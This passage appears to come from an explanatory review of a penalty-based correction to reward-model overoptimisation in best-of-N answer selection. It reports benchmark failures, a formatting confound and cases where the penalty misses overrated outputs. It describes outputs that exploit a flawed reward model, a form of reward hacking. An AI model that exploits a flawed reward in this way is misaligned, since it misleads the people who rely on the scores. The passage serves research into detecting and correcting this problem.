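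The method fails on the other two benchmarks. On both, the penalty alone did better than the combination, which means that OASST's scores made selection worse. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult and mostly non-mathematical tasks, selection by the combined score still lost 7.5 points between its peak and $N = 512$. Subtracting a penalty can't correct a reward model that tends to score worse answers higher, and a developer without labels wouldn't know when to drop the reward model.

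Accuracy also depends on which features the predictor learns to predict. When it was trained to imitate a randomly initialised network instead of the reward model, the best accuracy on GSM8K at $N = 512$ was 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for caution in the same experiment. Larger predictors reproduced the features more accurately but selected worse answers, probably because they also became good at predicting the features of unfamiliar answers.

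Part of the correction's benefit may come from formatting. Yu and colleagues describe a case in which the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1000, and the correction moved it to 996th. They think the penalty was high because the solution ignored the required answer format. A short, correct solution in the right format rose from 976th place to first. Comparing the correction with a simple format check would show how much of the gain depends on formatting.

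A penalty on unusual outputs can also miss overrated outputs and lower the scores of good ones. In the four-output example, best-of-N approaches a true reward of 1 if the misjudged outputs are unusual enough for the penalty to push them below the good ones, but the penalty changes nothing if they look ordinary. The worthless output in Wahi's example makes up half of the base model's draws, so a predictor trained on those draws would not mark it as unusual. The penalty might lower the score of a correct proof because it is original.
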